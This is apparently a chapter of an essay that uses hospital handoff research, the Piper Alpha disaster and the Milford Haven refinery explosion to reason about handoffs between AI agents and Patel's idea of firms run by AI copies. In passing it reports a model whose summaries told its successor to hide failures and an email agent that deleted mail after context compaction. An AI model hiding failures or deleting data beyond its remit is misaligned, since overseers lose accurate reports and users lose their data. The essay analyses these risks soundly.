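Hospitals face much the same choice as the designers of a ledger agent. Tired doctors make more mistakes, but shorter shifts mean more handoffs. When hospitals cut the hours of residents (doctors in training), critics worried that errors from the additional handoffs would offset the benefit of rest. A study of nine hospitals gives some idea of how much harm poor handoffs do. Investigations of two industrial disasters show what happens when handoff loss or attention loss combines with pressure to keep producing and people waiting for orders.

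### Patient handoffs in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) trained residents on children's wards in the United States and Canada to hand off patients, and reported the results in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They counted errors for six months, took six months to introduce the program, and counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions.

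The program's name, I-PASS, stands for the five parts of a good handoff:

- illness severity, or how sick the patient is
- patient summary, which covers what has happened so far and the current plan
- action list, or what the next doctor has to do
- situation awareness and contingency plans, or what might go wrong and how to respond
- synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back

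Residents also attended a two-hour workshop, practiced in role plays, and got feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs. These are the results per 100 admissions:

| Outcome | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 | −36% |
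| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |

The drop in preventable harm works out to about one fewer injury per 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4), so the residents must have used the time better. Written handoffs more often included all nine items the researchers checked for, such as allergies and contingency plans.

The study had no control group, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the program had started, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not. The rate of unpreventable harm also barely changed, which is some evidence against a general change in reporting or in how sick the patients were.

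The true effect may still be smaller than 23%. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall drop is about 17%. At three others, errors didn't fall significantly even though handoffs improved. Errors in taking a patient's history or doing a physical examination fell from 43 to zero. A drop that complete may be partly due to a change in how people recorded or classified these errors.

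Later studies give stronger evidence that I-PASS changes handoffs than that it protects patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 705 handoffs and found that eight of nine items were still better 18 months after the program began. It found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections, but these have many causes besides handoffs, so the study could have missed a real benefit. *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture* (Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the staff's rating of handoffs in a safety survey rose from 46% to 54% at a children's hospital where 567 physicians took part in a similar program. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) cites other research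 that found lasting improvements in patient safety.

Fixed headings seem to have helped doctors more than they helped the coding agents that took over unfinished repairs. One reason may be that a doctor usually knows the patient's allergies and only needs a reminder to mention them, while an agent often doesn't yet know what will matter. The doctors could also ask questions, whereas in Yibo Liu's chains the writer of a note had finished before its reader started, so nobody could check whether the reader had understood it.

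If better handoffs do less harm, a hospital can use shorter shifts, even though they require more handoffs. Similarly, less harmful handoffs make shorter ledgers worth splitting.

### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed it, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen had to rely mainly on witnesses because most of the physical evidence had sunk, as Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha*. Its account of the cause is therefore the most likely one, not a certain one. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes what the inquiry found:

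1. A pump was out of service for repair under one work permit. Workers had also removed its relief valve, which protects against excess pressure, under a second permit. They loosely fitted a metal blank in its place, which was hard to see from the pump.
2. The valve work was unfinished when the shift ended. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operating staff.
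3. At the handover, the two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve. Neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve.
4. Later in the new shift, the other pump failed. The control room staff knew only about the pump repair, so they had the first pump put back into service. Flammable vapor leaked from the blank and exploded.

The valve permit still existed, so the night shift could in principle have found it. But neither permit referred to the other, and they were probably in different rooms, so anyone who looked up the pump would have found one permit and had no reason to look for a second. An agent searching for the pump's number would also have missed the valve permit, unless somebody had written that number on it.

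Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls the failed handover one of many factors in the disaster. According to HSE's *Shift handover*, most accidents caused by poor communication between shifts have involved planned maintenance. HSE recommends that the two shifts communicate both face to face and in writing, that the incoming staff check what they hear, and that maintenance finish within one shift where possible, which avoids the need for a handover.

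Better handovers would not have solved everything, because the company had done little about the warnings it received. A senior technician had raised concerns about the permit system at company headquarters earlier that year. The company had also pleaded guilty over a worker's death that a permit problem had helped to cause. Yet the inquiry found that management took the lack of reported problems as a sign that the system was working, a failing it criticized (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

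Waiting for instructions led to more deaths on Piper Alpha. Managers on connected platforms knew something was wrong there, but not how serious it was, and assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. The explosion had cut off communications, so no instruction came, and they kept their pipelines running for another 30 to 60 minutes, which fed the fire. On Piper Alpha, 81 people died from smoke in the crew quarters, where they had been trained to wait, while the survivors found their own way to the sea.

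### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

The operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales had plenty of information but couldn't use it well. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how an electrical storm disrupted the plant on the morning of July 24, 1994. In one unit, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel overflowed into the flare system, a network of pipes for burning off excess gas, which couldn't handle the liquid. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

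HSE found that the large number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively, and that their screens gave no proper overview of the process. It also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Its account doesn't show how much difference fewer alarms would have made.

Alarms can arrive faster than an operator can read them. Suppose 20 arrive every minute and the operator needs six seconds to read and acknowledge each one. The operator can handle only 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 are unread. At 40 tokens each, all 600 alarms from that half hour would take up 24,000 tokens, a small part of a current model's context window.

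A model that read every alarm might still have missed the problem. The control system gave a false reading for the valve, and the clue was that liquid kept flowing in while none came out. The model would have had to connect those facts and trust them over the reading, which is harder than finding a single fact. Hundreds of alarms about nearby equipment could also have distracted it.

The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay, quoted at length in the Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015). Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden falls on the reader, not the sender. Simon concluded that a new department or computer reduces the load on the rest of an organization only if it takes in more of the information that others used to receive than it sends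 out.

Suppose an assistant condenses the plant manager's 300 overnight reports, each 400 words long, into a 600-word summary. At 240 words a minute, the manager saves more than eight hours of reading. But Simon's remedy for attention loss also creates a handoff, because the corroded valve has to be in a summary only one two-hundredth as long as the reports.

His argument applies less to AI because models read quickly. A person would need about 14 hours to read what the 200 engineers write in a day, but it all fits easily in a current model's context. The model's main limit is how reliably it can use what it has read.

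### Which causes need more than one party

A single agent would avoid some of the causes of these failures but not others:

| Cause | Example | Could a single agent have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reading capacity | Operators receive more alarms than they can use | Yes, if its context is longer than it can use well |
| Lossy summaries | A handover leaves out the relief valve | Yes, if it continues from its own notes |
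| Conflicting interests | A department hides a fault to protect its budget | Not within itself, but possibly with its owner or users |
| Withheld information | A technician keeps quiet to avoid blame | Not within one context, but possibly from people or later agents |
| Deference to rank | Staff wait for an order when they should act | Not within itself, but possibly toward the people in charge |

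The first two causes can affect someone who works alone. The other three need at least two parties, so giving all the work to one agent removes them from the work itself, but they can still arise between the agent and the people it works for. In the training runs Chu described, for example, a model wrote summaries telling its successor to hide failures.

These causes can be hard to tell apart after an accident. Piper Alpha's lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems. The operator may not have noticed any, may have thought them too minor to report, or may have kept quiet. A company that assumes the wrong explanation could spend a lot on better forms when its staff are afraid to speak up.

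An agent can make some bad decisions even when it has every fact and nobody to please. At Milford Haven, people tried to keep the unit running when they should have stopped it. An agent told both to maintain production and to keep the plant safe could make the same mistake.

Organizations also sometimes need deference. Summer Yue's email agent should have waited for an order, although the managers on the other platforms should have acted without one. An organization that replaces its staff with a single agent still has to decide when that agent should act on its own judgment.

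### A company made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI could remove most of these losses. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai himself depends on filtered reports and can't know the details of every project. In the imagined company, a central AI would send out specialized copies of itself and absorb what they learned. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, because the copies would share the numbers that models compute internally instead of using words. He also expects that no copy would put its own interests first, because they would all have the same aims.

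Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such companies will work. He is also writing about future AIs that can do almost anything a person can, so the failures of small models today don't refute him.

Part of his case doesn't depend on merging minds. Software can keep an exact record of everything an agent saw and did, and a copy can reread it. On Piper Alpha, by contrast, the day shift went home with knowledge that was in neither log. Yibo Liu's fresh agents, given the full record, did about as well as the agent that had been there from the start, which supports this part of the argument. The proofs that favor one agent also support it, though they assume that the agent uses its information perfectly.

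The claim about shared aims is weaker. Copies of a model start out the same, but each one's aims also depend on its context. The inbox agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment was the same model before and after compaction, but it deleted email only afterward. Copies with different jobs, such as cutting costs and preventing accidents, could also conflict. Patel expects a worse conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

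Commenters on Patel's essay disagreed about how much overhead coordination would add. One pointed out that if a company splits a fixed budget between two agents, each gets half the tokens and must use some of them to communicate. That commenter expected companies to favor single agents unless speed mattered. Another thought coordination would add almost no overhead, because developers can shape an AI's values far more than an employer can shape a person's. Shared values would reduce the need for supervision, but the agents would still have to tell one another what they had found.

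Simon's argument leads to a stronger objection, that perfect communication doesn't give the receiver more attention. If each of 30,000 copies sent the central AI 1,000 tokens a day, it would receive 30 million tokens a day, or 30 times what a 1-million-token window holds. It would have to summarize, search or ignore most of them. Sending internal numbers instead of words might pack more into each message, but the central AI would still have to pick out what mattered. Patel comes close to this point in a footnote suggesting that companies may want AIs to keep communicating in tokens because the limit forces them to compress information into insights.

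The central AI could avoid the limits of its context by training on the copies' experience, as Patel suggests by analogy with Tesla's self-driving software. But in a later essay, quoted in a July 2025 discussion of *I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem". Even if developers solve it, training doesn't guarantee that a model will remember a particular fact, such as which valve is missing today, so the AI would need to look that up in a record.

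Another of Patel's readers warned that a mistake in one copy would spread everywhere almost at once. Organizations rely on people checking one another's work, which works best when they make different mistakes. Two inspectors who each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same faults. For a similar reason, HSE wants incoming shifts to cross-check what they hear. If an agent on Piper Alpha had failed to register that the relief valve was missing, a copy that inherited its complete memory would have had no more reason than the night shift to leave the pump off.
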